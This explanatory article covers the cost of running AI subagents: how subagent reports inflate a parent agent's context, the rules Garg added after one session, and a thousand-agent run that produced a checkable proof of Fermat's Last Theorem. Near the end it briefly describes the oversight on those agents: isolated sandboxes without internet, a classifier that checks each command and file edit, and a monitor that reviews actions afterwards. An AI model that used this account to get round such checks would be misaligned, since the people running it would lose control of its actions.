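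Software that reads an agent's answer needs a way to detect whether the work has finished. In 210 of yunany90's 216 runs with subagents, the first result Claude Code returned contained no answer because the search was still running in the background. A script that read only this first result would have received at most 9% of the answers, although the subagents eventually found nearly everything.

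### What reports cost the parent

A subagent's budget usually covers its own work, but its report also takes up space in the parent's context window. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session with four subagents working on the same program. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5½ minutes, and running them in parallel roughly halved the wait. The parent then checked on a subagent and received its entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and later did the same thing again.

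When Garg asked the parent what had been most wasteful, it named these checks rather than the four subagents. Garg treats this ranking as a hypothesis because the parent was judging its own mistake and there were no per-call token counts. But the transcripts were real and stayed in the parent's context for the rest of the session.

A model processes its context again on every turn, although many providers store recently processed text and charge less to reuse it. Suppose reuse costs a tenth of the normal price. A report of r tokens that stays in the context for n more turns then costs as much as

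r × (1 + 0.1n)

tokens at the full price. With 50 turns to go, a 30,000-token transcript costs as much as 180,000 tokens and a 500-token summary as much as 3,000. With only five turns to go, the transcript costs as much as 45,000. The same report is therefore more expensive early in a job, when the parent has many turns left.

A very cheap subagent's report can cost more than its work. If a subagent processes 100,000 tokens on a model that costs a tenth as much as the parent's, its work costs as much as 10,000 of the parent's tokens. If it returns a 2,000-token report when the parent has 100 turns left, the report costs as much as another 22,000. Asking for a shorter report could therefore save more than finding an even cheaper model. Checking on progress has the same lasting cost, so a language-model parent should check less often than if it paid for each check only once.

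Garg believes that the harm to the parent's attention matters more than the price. As text accumulates, the model gets worse at picking out what is relevant, and a larger context window only makes room for more irrelevant text. Garg presents this as a belief rather than a measurement, but Anthropic also lists worse performance in a crowded context as a reason to use subagents. Subagents help with this only if they leave most of what they read out of their reports to the parent.

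After the session, Garg added rules to the parent's standing instructions. The parent should normally start two to four subagents at a time, and before starting five or more it should consider merging tasks that involve the same files. It should answer questions about progress from the information it already has, without fetching transcripts. Garg chose the numbers while working with Claude Sonnet 5 and warns that they aren't universal.

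The merging rule came from another kind of waste, in which two of the four subagents worked on the same part of the program and each had to learn how it worked before doing anything useful. Claude Code can also avoid this with a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. Anthropic notes that a fork is cheaper than a new subagent when the task depends on that conversation, because it can reuse text the provider has already stored. But a fork has to run on its parent's model, so the user can't also save money by choosing a cheaper one.

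Garg also considered requiring the user to approve every subagent before it starts, but expected to start approving requests without reading them. The final version leaves routine budgets to the parent and asks for approval only when the parent requests an unusually large group of subagents or when it is unclear which subagent is responsible for a file.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs, and a researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise.

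*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used neither the platform nor the researcher's guidance. One lead agent and 999 helpers produced a proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team, and their proof was a seventh as long. People made some of the budget decisions before the run and left others to the agents.

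| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| How many agents to run, and on which model | People |
| Which 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself | People |
| What each agent could access | People |
| How to divide the proof into tasks | The lead |
| Which helper worked on which task | The lead, and helpers claiming tasks |
| When to remind the lead of the time left | Software that people had set up |

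A third of six billion tokens is two billion, or about two million per agent. People didn't have to predict how hard each of the 60 statements would be, because the agents could divide the work as they went. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, one every hour and a half on average, and each also encouraged it to continue. The encouragement probably helped, since Anthropic's guide to prompting Fable 5.2 warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task.

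The second run finished sooner, but its newer model and head start could explain the whole saving in tokens, so the smaller token count doesn't show that a thousand agents are more efficient than a few dozen. The second team started with 47 proved results from the first project, the list of intermediate statements, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Its thousand agents ran for 28.7 hours, or 28,700 agent-hours, while 50 agents running for 11 days would make 13,200.

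A much smaller team can also finish a large project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 per session. Both team sizes worked for their tasks, but neither result shows what half as many agents would have achieved.

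The Fermat team also limited how much the lead had to read. One 1,000-token report from each of the 999 helpers would have added up to about a million tokens. Instead, the agents recorded tasks, notes and finished work in a shared database, where each could look up what it needed. A separate program checked the submitted proofs, so the lead didn't have to judge them. Most work can't be checked so reliably with so little computation. A thousand subagents looking for the cause of the shop's double charges could produce hundreds of plausible explanations, and the parent would have to investigate them.

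People controlled the agents' actions separately from their thinking. Each agent worked in an isolated sandbox with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.

The isolated environments also solved a resource shortage that a token budget would not have prevented. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. For the thousand-agent run, they gave each agent its own small virtual machine.
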